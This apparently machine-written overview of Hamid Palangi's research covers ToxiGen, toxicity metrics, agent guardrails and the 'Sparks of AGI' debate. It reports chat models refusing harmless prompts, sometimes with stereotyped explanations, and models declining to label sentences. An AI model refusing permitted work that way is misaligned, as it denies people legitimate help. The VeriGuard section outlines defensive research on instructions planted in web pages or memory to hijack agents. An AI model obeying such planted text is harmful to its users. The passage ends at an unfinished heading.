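# Hamid Palangi on LLM toxicity, safety evaluation and "Sparks of AGI"

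## Who is Hamid Palangi, and what has he worked on?

Hamid Palangi is a machine-learning researcher at Google who previously worked at Microsoft Research. Outside his field, people know him mostly for two joint works. ToxiGen (2022) is a large set of machine-written sentences about minority groups, which he and his co-authors built to train and test toxicity classifiers, models that label text as hateful or harmless. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), a Microsoft study of OpenAI's GPT-4, claims that GPT-4 shows early signs of general intelligence, which other researchers dispute.

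Most of the public information about Hamid Palangi's career path comes from a 2020 interview in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Series to Highlight Young Professionals in Signal Processing*. He studied electrical engineering at a teacher-training university in Tehran, took a second bachelor's degree in teaching English, and then did a master's at Sharif University of Technology. After about a year at a start-up, he moved to Vancouver for a doctorate at the University of British Columbia. He began in compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than are normally needed. In 2012, three months after he started, Li Deng of Microsoft Research gave a talk in Palangi's department on speech recognition with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Palangi's advisers let him pursue the subject, and his doctoral work expanded to speech and then to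 web search. After internships, he took a full-time post at Microsoft Research, where his later projects included Orca, a small model trained on a larger model's explanations, and Eureka, a framework for evaluating models.

By October 2025, Palangi was at Google. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, lists his affiliation as Google Cloud AI Research. His Google Research staff page, *Hamid Palangi*, lists papers but gives no job title or starting date.

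A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next character or word. In the interview, Palangi recalled hearing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, present one at a 2013 conference in Vancouver. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever had trained it on Wikipedia. The prompt, which is the text a user gives a model to continue or answer, was "The meaning of life is". The model continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then drifted into nonsense. Palangi compared this with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which continued the same prompt with the grammatical phrase "not to have a perfect understanding of the world in its entirety".

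### Search clicks and image captions

A search engine that only matches words will miss a good page that uses different ones. In *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015) trained a network to turn each query and page title into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a query and a suitable title have embeddings that are close together.

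Their recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running vector after each, so the vector at the last word carries information about the whole sentence. Gates control how much of each new word enters the network's memory. Training such a network takes many pairs of sentences with similar meaning. Hand-labelled pairs were scarce, so the authors took 200,000 pairs from the logs of a commercial search engine, each made up of a query and the title of a page that a user had clicked. For each query, they also drew other titles at random, usually four, as wrong answers.

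Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. For every wrong title j the training procedure computes a gap,

Δⱼ = cosine(query, clicked title) − cosine(query, wrong title j),

and adjusts the network to reduce log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−γΔⱼ)), where γ is a fixed scaling number. This quantity shrinks as the clicked title pulls ahead of the wrong ones. Once training is over, a new query should land near the titles that people tend to click for such queries, and the engine can rank pages by cosine.

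Palangi and his co-authors examined the network's gates and memory cells to see what it had learned. For the query "hotels in shanghai" and a clumsy page title about Shanghai hotels, accommodation, discounts and reservations, the gates nearly closed on "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", so those words hardly moved the title's vector away from the query's. Some memory cells had also specialised, with one responding to words about food and two others to words about health.

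The network scored 33.1% on a standard measure of the top-ranked result, using queries that trained assessors had judged. The best earlier neural model of the same size scored 31.8%, and BM25, a classic word-matching formula, scored 30.5%. The gain is statistically significant but small. In this paper, "document" means only the title. The paper later won an IEEE Signal Processing Society Best Paper Award.

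At Microsoft, Palangi also worked on models that combine text and images. In *Unified Vision-Language Pre-Training for Image Captioning and VQA* (2019), Zhou, Palangi and colleagues first trained a network on about 3 million captioned images from the web. They hid some of the caption words and trained the network to fill them in from the picture and the remaining words, a stage called pretraining. They then trained it further on smaller, task-specific datasets (fine-tuning), once for writing captions and once for answering questions about pictures. On Flickr30k, a captioning set with about 30,000 training images, pretraining raised the score on one common measure from 56.8 to 67.4. On the much larger COCO set, the same measure rose only from 114.3 to 116.9, and accuracy on picture questions rose from 70.0% to 70.7%.

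### Tensor product representations

The Shanghai example worked because someone looked for a pattern in the numbers. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had long proposed building networks whose numbers have a readable structure from the start. In a tensor product representation, each item (the filler) has a vector, each position it can occupy (the role) has another, and multiplying the two vectors links the item to its position.

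Take "dog bites man" and leave the verb aside. Let dog = (1, 2), man = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Simply adding the two nouns gives (4, 3), which is also what "man bites dog" gives, so the order is lost. The tensor product instead multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. This makes a small grid for each noun, and the grids add up:

```
dog with subject     man with object        sentence
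     1  0                 0  3                1  3
     2  0         +       0  1         =      2  1
```

Multiplying the sentence grid by the subject vector (1, 0) shows who did the biting. The first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), the dog. Multiplying by the object vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the man. For "man bites dog", the grid has rows 3, 1 and 1, 2, and multiplying by the subject vector gives the man. The results are exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so multiplying by one cancels the word in the other role. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) used this arithmetic for logical inference in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*.

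In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (2017), Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues let a network learn its own fillers (symbols) and roles. They trained it without grammatical labels on SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) The network had 100 symbols and 20 roles available for each word, and a penalty during training pushed it towards selecting one of each.

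Afterwards the authors checked which words the model had assigned to each role and symbol. Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96% were determiners such as "the" and "an". Role 10 distinguished "areas" from "area" every time. One symbol grouped occupations together, and another grouped countries and regions. The match with grammar was loose in places. Verbs and adjectives made up 82% of the words in role 17, but only 4% of all verbs were assigned to that role, and some symbols had no identifiable meaning.

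Palangi and his coauthors say this readability did not reduce performance. Their model scored 76.3 on SQuAD's test set, against 76.8 for the system they had modified. But the version with this score had 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the readable roles came from the smaller version, so the evidence for readability and for performance comes from different networks.

The approach was meant to help explain the model's mistakes. For example, when asked what genre of TV show *Doctor Who* is, the model answered "Time Lord". The authors traced the error to the "Who" in the title, which the model had assigned to the symbol for question words, so it answered a "who" question. They described this sort of error analysis as "in its infancy".

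Palangi expressed the same aim in the 2020 interview. He said developers should "have an understanding of internal mechanisms inside the current huge black-box models", so that they can explain each decision and "go back and fix them whenever necessary if possible". He described his own work on such representations as early steps. The interview is the only place where he sets out his views at length in his own name. For the years since, readers have to rely on papers he co-wrote.

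### VeriGuard: checking what an agent does

Much of his work at Google concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools to run code, query a database or send an email. His work listed by Google Research includes a method for designing teams of agents, a way to teach computer use from internet videos, and a benchmark that tests the reasoning behind forecasts as well as the numbers.

VeriGuard, a paper on the safety of AI agents, argues that methods built for harmful text, such as toxicity and bias filters, are not enough once a model can act. An agent can leak a patient's records or delete files without producing an offensive word. It can also be tricked by instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or in its stored memory. ToxiGen belongs to the text-safety work that is, by this argument, too narrow for agents.

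The system has two stages. Before the agent runs, a user states a rule in plain words, for instance that the agent may not email addresses outside the company. A language model turns the rule into a short Python program, the policy, and separately writes down formal conditions that the policy must satisfy. Then come three rounds of checking:

1. A language model looks for ambiguities in the rule and puts questions to the user, or picks the likeliest reading if no user is available.
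2. It writes test cases, runs the policy on them and repairs it when one fails.
3. Nagini, a verification tool for Python, tries to prove that whenever the stated preconditions hold before the policy runs, the stated postconditions hold after it. A failed proof yields an error report for another round of repair.

In the second stage, while the agent is working, VeriGuard intercepts each action before it happens. A language model extracts the relevant facts, such as the list of recipients, and the policy allows or refuses the action. After a refusal, the system can end the whole task, block the action, stop only the offending tool call, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan. Combining the last two gave the best results. Asking for a new plan without blocking anything let 11.9% of attacks through.

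Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four models from 2025 on the Agent Security Bench, which uses four kinds of attack on agents. They compared it with a simpler guardrail that gives a language model the same information and asks it directly whether an action breaks the rules. All figures are percentages averaged over the four kinds of attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, simple guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
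|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard and the simple guardrail both cut successful attacks to zero for every model, but agents completed more of their legitimate work with VeriGuard (last two columns). On a separate test of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made no errors. On another about web browsing, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, slightly below the 98.4% of a rival system called AGrail.

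The formal proof's contribution is harder to determine. When the authors added the components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they turned on verification, so this benchmark cannot show any further security benefit from it. The proof also covers less than the phrase "formal guarantee" suggests. It shows that the policy matches the written conditions, but a language model wrote those conditions, and the authors acknowledge that a user still has to check them by hand. A language model also supplies the facts that the policy judges at run time, and no proof covers that step.

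### EURO and ACUTE: when to trust an answer

People who use a model's answers also need to know which ones to rely on. The usual test of a confidence score is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be right.

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), with Palangi as the last author, point out that the standard measure of calibration error gives the same perfect score of zero to two different models. One gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The other reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. Confidence estimates of 75% for every right answer and 25% for every wrong one score worse than both, although a user who accepted only answers rated above 50% would accept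 every right answer and no wrong ones.

Their replacement is EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". It starts from a threshold u, the confidence a user demands before acting on an answer. The riskier the task, the higher the threshold, and the more it counts to turn down a wrong answer. In a slightly rearranged form,

EURO(u) = ((1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected) / ((1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers).

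A perfect estimator scores 1, and one that leads the user to trust every wrong answer and reject every right one scores 0. For the model that always outputs 70%, a user with a threshold of 0.5 trusts every answer, which gives a score of 35/50, or 0.70. At a threshold of 0.9, the user rejects every answer, and the score is 27/34, or about 0.79. The score is lowest at a threshold of 0.7, where it is 0.5. An earlier measure from this line of work relied on the assumption that declining to answer always earns nothing, and *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) presents EURO as the version without that assumption.

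ACUTE is the group's method for producing better confidence scores. It summarizes a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing an answer, and feeds the summary to a small classifier. The classifier, trained on past answers, estimates the probability that the new answer is right, and that probability is the confidence score. This is close to what Palangi asked for in 2020, though the classifier doesn't explain its estimates.

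Subramani and colleagues tested ACUTE on six models and three tasks, averaging EURO over all thresholds. On multiple-choice questions, the best version of ACUTE scored 0.83, against 0.79 for the best standard way of correcting a model's confidence. The scores were 0.88 and 0.78 on tool calls, where a model must write a correct command for another program, and 0.78 and 0.77 on summaries of scientific papers. An estimator that always gives the same figure averages 0.75 if half the answers are right, and about 0.77 in the 70-out-of-100 example, so the gain on tool calls is large and the gain on summaries is close to zero. The models' raw probabilities scored 0.72, 0.53 and 0.66 on the three tasks, worse than a constant figure would.

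With one model, the method needed only 25 example tool calls to beat the standard corrections trained on 1,000, and it adds negligible computing time. It requires access to a model's activations, which developers have but most customers of a commercial model do not. The six models were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest in a follow-up test had 30 billion.

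## What does a ToxiGen score show about a language model?

A "ToxiGen score" can come from three tests. Researchers can compare the probability a model assigns to the dataset's harmful sentences with the probability it assigns to the harmless ones, ask the model to label the sentences, or give it the sentences as prompts and score what it writes next. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

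When Palangi and his co-authors built the ToxiGen dataset, toxicity classifiers flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a minority and missed hateful ones without slurs or swearwords. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) traced both mistakes to the training data. Earlier datasets came mostly from social media, where much of the hate is explicit and minorities often come up because someone is attacking them. In one widely used collection, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such posts can do well by treating the word "Jewish" as a sign of hate. A platform that relies on it will delete harmless posts about the minorities it is trying to protect.

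### How GPT-3 wrote the sentences

The authors wanted equal numbers of toxic and benign sentences about each of 13 groups, nearly all without explicit abuse. They collected harmless examples from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums. They gave these to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added the best sentences it wrote to the examples, and repeated the process. This produced 26 sets of prompts, one toxic and one benign for each group.

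To get a new sentence, they drew five examples at random from a set and put them in a bulleted list, leaving a last bullet empty for GPT-3 to fill in. The new sentence took the same label as its examples, called the prompt label. The finished dataset has 274,186 sentences, and 98.2% contain no word from a list of profanities.

Sentences made this way are not necessarily hard for a classifier. For 14,174 of them the authors therefore used ALICE, which brings a classifier into the writing. At each step it ranks the possible next words by

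0.5 × log p(word, given the sentence so far) + 0.5 × log p(target label, given the sentence with that word added).

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT, an existing classifier of abusive language. The target label is the opposite of the prompt's, so ALICE uses toxic prompts to search for hateful sentences that HateBERT would label benign, and benign prompts to search for harmless sentences that HateBERT would label toxic.

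Suppose that after a toxic prompt, GPT-3 gives word A a probability of 0.4 and word B 0.2, while HateBERT gives the sentence a 0.1 probability of being benign with A and 0.6 with B. If ALICE weights the two models equally, it ranks the words in the same order as the product of their two probabilities. The product is 0.04 for A and 0.12 for B, so ALICE ranks B higher, although GPT-3 alone would rank A higher.

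ToxiGen compares sentences that GPT-3 generated from 125 prompts with ALICE and with ordinary decoding. HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the ALICE sentences and 16.8% of the ordinary ones. But ALICE can also lead the classifier to label a sentence benign by steering GPT-3 towards milder text. Human raters gave the ALICE sentences from toxic prompts an average of 2.97 on a five-point scale of harm, against 3.75 for the ordinary ones. Some sentences labelled toxic are therefore not toxic.

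### How reliable are the labels?

For a test set, three crowd workers rated each of 792 sentences. The majority thought a human had written the sentence in 90.5% of cases. The raters' agreement on toxicity was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for this field, since *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) lists 0.46 and 0.51 for two other datasets. Raters can still agree and be wrong. They didn't flag one sentence that thanks an online movement by its initials, probably because they didn't know the movement is misogynistic.

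Most sentences in the dataset have no human rating, only the label of the prompt that produced them. In the 125-prompt comparison, raters found 67.7% of the ordinary sentences and 40.3% of the ALICE sentences from the 62 toxic prompts to be toxic. If the higher rate held for all of the roughly 137,000 sentences labelled toxic, about 44,000 would have the wrong label, though this is a rough extrapolation from a small sample. In a larger sample in the paper's appendix, raters judged 8,960 sentences and agreed with the toxic label for 57.9% of the ordinary sentences and 66.9% of the ALICE ones, which implies about 57,000 wrong labels. ALICE's effect on label quality is unclear, because raters agreed with its toxic labels less often than with the ordinary ones in the small sample but more often in the large one, where the two methods did not share prompts. The benign labels are much more accurate,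 with 90% and 93% confirmed.

The paper's abstract reports that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. That percentage appears to describe sentences the raters had already judged toxic, so it doesn't test the prompt labels.

Atil and colleagues re-annotated text from ToxiGen and other datasets and call ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy". They attribute the noise to the assumption that a toxic prompt always yields a toxic sentence. Hartvigsen and colleagues had themselves described the prompt label as "slightly noisy, though largely accurate", which understates the noise in the toxic half. They also trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-rated sentences and published its predictions for the whole dataset as alternative labels. ToxiGen users now have good reason to use these labels, or the human-rated sentences, instead of the prompt labels.

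Despite this noise, training on ToxiGen improved classifiers. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa and tested them on three collections of human-written text. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic sentence higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
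|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ToxiGen's rated sentences | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains on human writing are much smaller than the gains on ToxiGen itself, which suggests that the classifiers partly learned GPT-3's style. Atil and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models, whose accuracy was 20% higher on the GPT-3 sentences in the test set than on the human ones. A classifier with a high ToxiGen score will probably catch less human-written hate than the score suggests.

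### The safety score

A year after ToxiGen, Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, used its human ratings to test language models directly. They took 24 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and 6,541 rated sentences. For each sentence they computed the model's perplexity,

P = exp(−average of log p(word, given the earlier words)).

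A model that gave every word a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. Likelier sentences have lower values. (BERT-type models read in both directions, so for those the authors used a close substitute.)

They then divided each perplexity by the sentence's toxicity rating, which runs from 1 to 5, and compared every harmful sentence with every benign one. The safety score is the share of these pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity, counting ties as half. A score of 1 would mean that every harmful sentence was less likely than every benign one, and a score of 0 would mean the opposite. All 24 models scored below 0.5 for all 13 groups, which the authors call "far worse than an ideal system".

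The result depends heavily on the division. Averaged over the GPT-2 versions, the logarithm of perplexity was 3.45 for benign sentences and 3.67 for harmful ones. These correspond to perplexities of about 31 and 39, so the harmful sentences were less likely under GPT-2. Elsewhere, for a dataset without individual ratings, the paper uses average weights of 1 for benign text and 2.25 for harmful text. Dividing the perplexities by those weights gives about 31 and 17, which makes the harmful text look more likely.

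This calculation uses averages, but each ToxiGen sentence has its own rating. Harmful sentences are rated 4 or 5 and benign ones 1 to 3, however, and even the smallest gap, 4 against 3, would reverse the order for a pair of sentences at GPT-2's averages (39 ÷ 4 is about 9.8 for the harmful sentence, and 31 ÷ 3 is about 10.3 for the benign one).

Before scaling, all 24 models assigned the harmful sentences a lower probability on average. If GPT-2's log-perplexities roughly follow a bell curve, their averages and spread imply that the harmful sentence is less likely in about 56% of pairs. After scaling, the published safety scores for the GPT-2 versions average between 0.28 and 0.30. The paper says the scaling emphasises how harmful a sentence is, but doesn't discuss how it reverses the result. A safety score below 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a model assigns hateful text a higher probability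 than harmless text.

The score might still be useful for comparing models, since all of them are scored against the same ratings. Hosseini and colleagues found that larger models scored lower in most model families, and they suggest that larger networks memorise more of the implicit toxicity in their training text. The weighting may also explain part of this. It reverses fewer pairs when a model's perplexities vary widely, which pushes the score up towards 0.5. DistilRoBERTa, a compressed model, has a wider spread of perplexities than the much bigger RoBERTa-large and a higher safety score for every group.

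### Labelling the sentences and continuing them

Recent chat models can also do the classifier's job. *Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft evaluation that Palangi co-wrote, tested how well nine models from 2023 and 2024 could label the 8,960 rated sentences as toxic or neutral. Five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, got more than 84% right. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did much worse, and often scored over 40 percentage points lower on toxic sentences than on neutral ones.

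A main reason for these four models' low scores was that they often refused to answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model avoids the subject rather than that it fails to recognise hate. The effect is similar for someone filtering comments, and the authors consider these models unsuitable for content moderation. GPT-4o was the most balanced, with 86.1% overall, but it scored only 75% on sentences about Jewish people. Almost every model showed a gap of more than 10 points for that group.

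In a separate test, the same nine models continued about 1,550 toxic or neutral statements, and a version of GPT-4 rated the toxicity of each continuation from 1 to 5. Seven models averaged below 1.5. Mistral Large and the GPT-4 version that did the rating averaged higher, although both had been good at labelling. The Claude models had been poor at labelling but wrote some of the least toxic text. Balachandran and colleagues traced fluctuations in Mistral Large's results to variation in GPT-4's ratings.

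### Llama 2's near-zero toxicity

Meta used the continuation test to show how much safer its new chat models were. In *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers report that the 33-billion-parameter Llama 1 model produced toxic text in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the group. For the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rate was zero for eleven of the 13 groups and at most 0.17% for the other two. The researchers caution that existing benchmarks may not thoroughly test whether a chat model avoids toxic content in conversation.

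Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, suspected that the models had improved on the benchmark but kept the stereotypes behind it. They identified the stereotype in each hateful example used to seed ToxiGen and wrote a harmless, unfinished sentence related to it. Each prompt used a first name or surname associated with a group instead of naming the group. In one prompt, a person boards a plane. The model completed the sentence with a trip to Hawaii when the person was called John, but declined when he was called Mohammed, on the ground that references to violent acts are inappropriate, although the prompt did not mention violence.

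The researchers ran 1,792 such prompts three times on each of four models and labelled all 21,504 replies by hand. Llama 1 gave harmful answers 6% of the time, and the Llama 2 chat models almost never did. The 70-billion-parameter chat model refused outright in 35% of its replies, and in another 9% it gave what they call a harmful refusal, in which the explanation itself contains the stereotype. The two smaller chat models gave harmful refusals 3% of the time. The researchers also trained the same type of classifier that Meta had used, and it scored every reply as non-toxic. The refusals are polite, and readers can see the harm only if they read the reply alongside the prompt.

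The largest model refused more often with Muslim names than with white American names. With Muslim names, it refused 40% of the time and gave harmful refusals another 10% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for white American names. Much of the problem is therefore general over-caution, which affected every group, while the gap between groups is smaller. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to safety benchmarks, learning to pass those particular tests. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers could not confirm it because they had no access to the training process.

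ToxiGen was still in use in 2026 as a source of difficult prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which proposes a way for models to detoxify their own output, used it as a "stress" test for four small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Between 34% and 40% of their replies counted as toxic. These figures are not comparable with Llama 2's near-zero results, because the share of toxic replies depends on which prompts the testers choose, how they score the replies and what score they count as toxic. There are also harder tests than ToxiGen. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that prompts selected from real chats, some of them written to get around safeguards, drew more toxic replies than equally toxic ToxiGen prompts from all four models tested, including Orca 2, which Palangi helped to develop.

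### GPT-4 as user and grader

People caught the harmful refusals by reading whole exchanges, which is slow. Microsoft researchers, Palangi among them, had already proposed a way to automate such reading. In the system that Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, experts first write templates that tell GPT-4 what kind of user to play and which topics to raise. GPT-4 then holds a conversation with the model under test. Afterwards GPT-4 grades the conversation against written guidelines, which define the harm, give examples and state what counts as a defect, such as a severity of 7 or more out of 10. The result is a defect rate:

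defect rate = conversations that meet the definition of a defect ÷ all conversations tested.

The authors tried this on three unnamed models. The models' defect rates for hateful content ranged from 13.2% to 14.9%. They differed more on copyrighted material. One model reproduced song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant conversations, and the other two did so in 17.9%.

These numbers depend on how accurately GPT-4 grades. The authors checked its grading on 266 examples of groundedness, which is whether an answer follows from the documents supplied with the question. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave the same score as the human raters in 60% of cases and came within one point in 80.5%. The paper doesn't report how often two people would agree with each other, so it is hard to tell whether 60% is poor or close to the best possible. It also gives no agreement figures for hateful content, where people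 disagree a lot.

Magooda and colleagues also report that GPT-4 sometimes justified a grade by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist, and that it could grade the same conversation differently on a second pass. They recommend grading several times and taking the most common result. When GPT-4 plays the user, it may also fail to write the way some groups of people do, and the test would then miss harms to them. They warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that the system failed none of the tests in that set, not that there is no chance of harm. Because overlooking harmful text is probably worse than flagging harmless text, they advise treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound.

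## Did GPT-4 show "sparks" of general intelligence?

GPT-4, which did the grading in that system, is also the subject of the most disputed paper Palangi has co-written. In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced the model, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and 13 co-authors, including Palangi, posted the roughly 155-page "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They present the tests as joint work, so no particular test can be credited to Palangi.

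### What the authors claimed

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* makes claims of different strength about GPT-4. Axios, in *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), picked out the mildest, that GPT-4 "is a significant step towards AGI". The abstract goes further and suggests that one could reasonably see the model as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Elsewhere the paper says that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". A reader can accept that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI without accepting that it already had general intelligence, but much of the later argument confuses the two claims.

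"Sparks of AGI" takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The paper uses "AGI" to mean having these abilities at or above human level. It describes GPT-4's performance as "strikingly close to human-level" on tasks from mathematics and coding to medicine, law and psychology, but acknowledges in the introduction that its approach is subjective and informal.

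Bubeck gave the reasons for that approach in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so any standard benchmark might have been in it. The makers of BIG-bench, a large benchmark from Google, had hidden a code in their files to guard against this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Most benchmarks were also too easy for it. Exams for people have a different problem, because they assume things that are true of people. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, but it could not remember one day's work the next, which interviewers don't test because they assume any candidate can. So Bubeck and his colleagues made up questions that they thought nobody had asked before, put them to an early, unreleased version of the model, and judged the answers themselves.

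### Eggs, a unicorn and arithmetic

One question was how to make a stable stack from a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed setting the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and laying the laptop on top to give a flat surface for the next layer. A good answer requires some information about which objects are fragile and which are flat. But this is a single answer, the model only had to describe the objects, and advice about spreading weight over fragile things is common in writing.

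Bubeck's favourite example was a unicorn that he asked GPT-4 to draw in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. The model wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable one. The team then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked the model to restore it, which it did. Restoring the horn is a better test than drawing the animal, because the model has to work out from the code which shape is the head. GPT-4 also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though only the verse was new, since many textbooks already contain a proof.

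Bubeck said in the Microsoft Research interview that he couldn't distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. One of his examples was the thoughtful advice it gave him after an argument with his wife. This is weak evidence because advice columns are full of similar arguments.

The arithmetic tests are more informative, because "Sparks of AGI" counted right answers and varied the conditions. GPT-4 often failed at sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when it had to answer at once. When asked to write down the intermediate steps first, it got every sum right with numbers up to 40, and 90% right with numbers up to 200. Writing the steps lets the model record 13,224 and 27,946 before it adds them. If it answers directly, it has to produce the first digit of 41,170 immediately.

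"Sparks of AGI" devotes a whole section to this inability to plan ahead and suggests that it comes from producing text one word at a time. In the interview, Bubeck illustrated it with a puzzle, which is to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result goes from 588 to another number, such as 858. A person tries different digits until one works (31 in place of 21). GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and wrote that it would work. This mistake then became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further mistakes to justify the first one.

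"Sparks of AGI" also reported weaknesses other than planning. GPT-4 named the wrong gate when asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. When given programming functions that did the reverse of what they normally do, it used them as if they worked normally. It had no memory of earlier sessions. The paper also listed poor calibration, inconsistency and sensitivity to the wording of a question among the problems still to solve.

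### The objections and the replies

Outside researchers could not repeat the tests. According to a New York Times report of May 2023, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, the team had used a version that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of such models, added that OpenAI had revealed neither the architecture nor the training data, so readers had to take everything on faith. This objection is sound for the individual results but has less force against the broader claim, because anyone could test the released GPT-4, and if that version really was weaker, any success it had supported the claim.

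Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who had co-written ToxiGen with Palangi, pointed in the same report to the team's admission that its method might not meet scientific standards. The team chose the examples and didn't say how often it got a good answer when it asked the same question again. Ece Kamar, a co-author of both papers, told the newspaper that the behaviours "are not always consistent". Selection matters more for a model than for a person because, as Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones in people but not in AI. Bubeck replied that creative tasks have no single right answer to score against. That's true of a film review, but the team could have asked the egg question 30 times and counted how many of the suggested stacks would stand up.

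GPT-4 may also have seen something like the answers in training. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, called OpenAI's check for this "superficial and sloppy". They took sensitivity to wording as a sign of memorisation, citing a case in which ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) failed a business-school exam question after Mitchell changed a few details in ways that would not fool a person. The best answer to this in the "Sparks" paper is the restored horn, since it is hard to see where GPT-4 could have copied it from. There are also possible explanations besides copying and reasoning. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces many of the models' failures to their training in predicting the next word. It also calls it remarkable that a system trained this way can decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, even imperfectly.

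The definition drew two complaints. Marcus asked whether a calculator or Siri might also count as an early, incomplete AGI, and the paper gives no threshold that would exclude them. Bender and Hanna, in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, objected to its source, a 1994 statement that Linda Gottfredson wrote in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. When they told Bubeck about this, he and his co-authors removed the citation and the definition, which dealt with the source but left the paper's central term even less precise. Bender and Hanna also argue that any idea of measurable general intelligence is racist at its root. That is a much larger claim, and a list of abilities such as planning and abstract thought doesn't depend on Gottfredson's views about race.

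Finally, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Sap saw the paper as a case of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois told Wired, in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), that the paper "makes some really over-the-top claims" after showing interesting phenomena. The title added to the impression of publicity. Bubeck and his co-author Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research, said they chose it because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. But the paper also has a section on what GPT-4 can't do, which would be unusual in an advertisement. Six months later, eight Microsoft researchers, including Palangi, published much harsher findings about GPT-4 and thanked Lee for his early feedback.

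### CogEval: can a model use a map?

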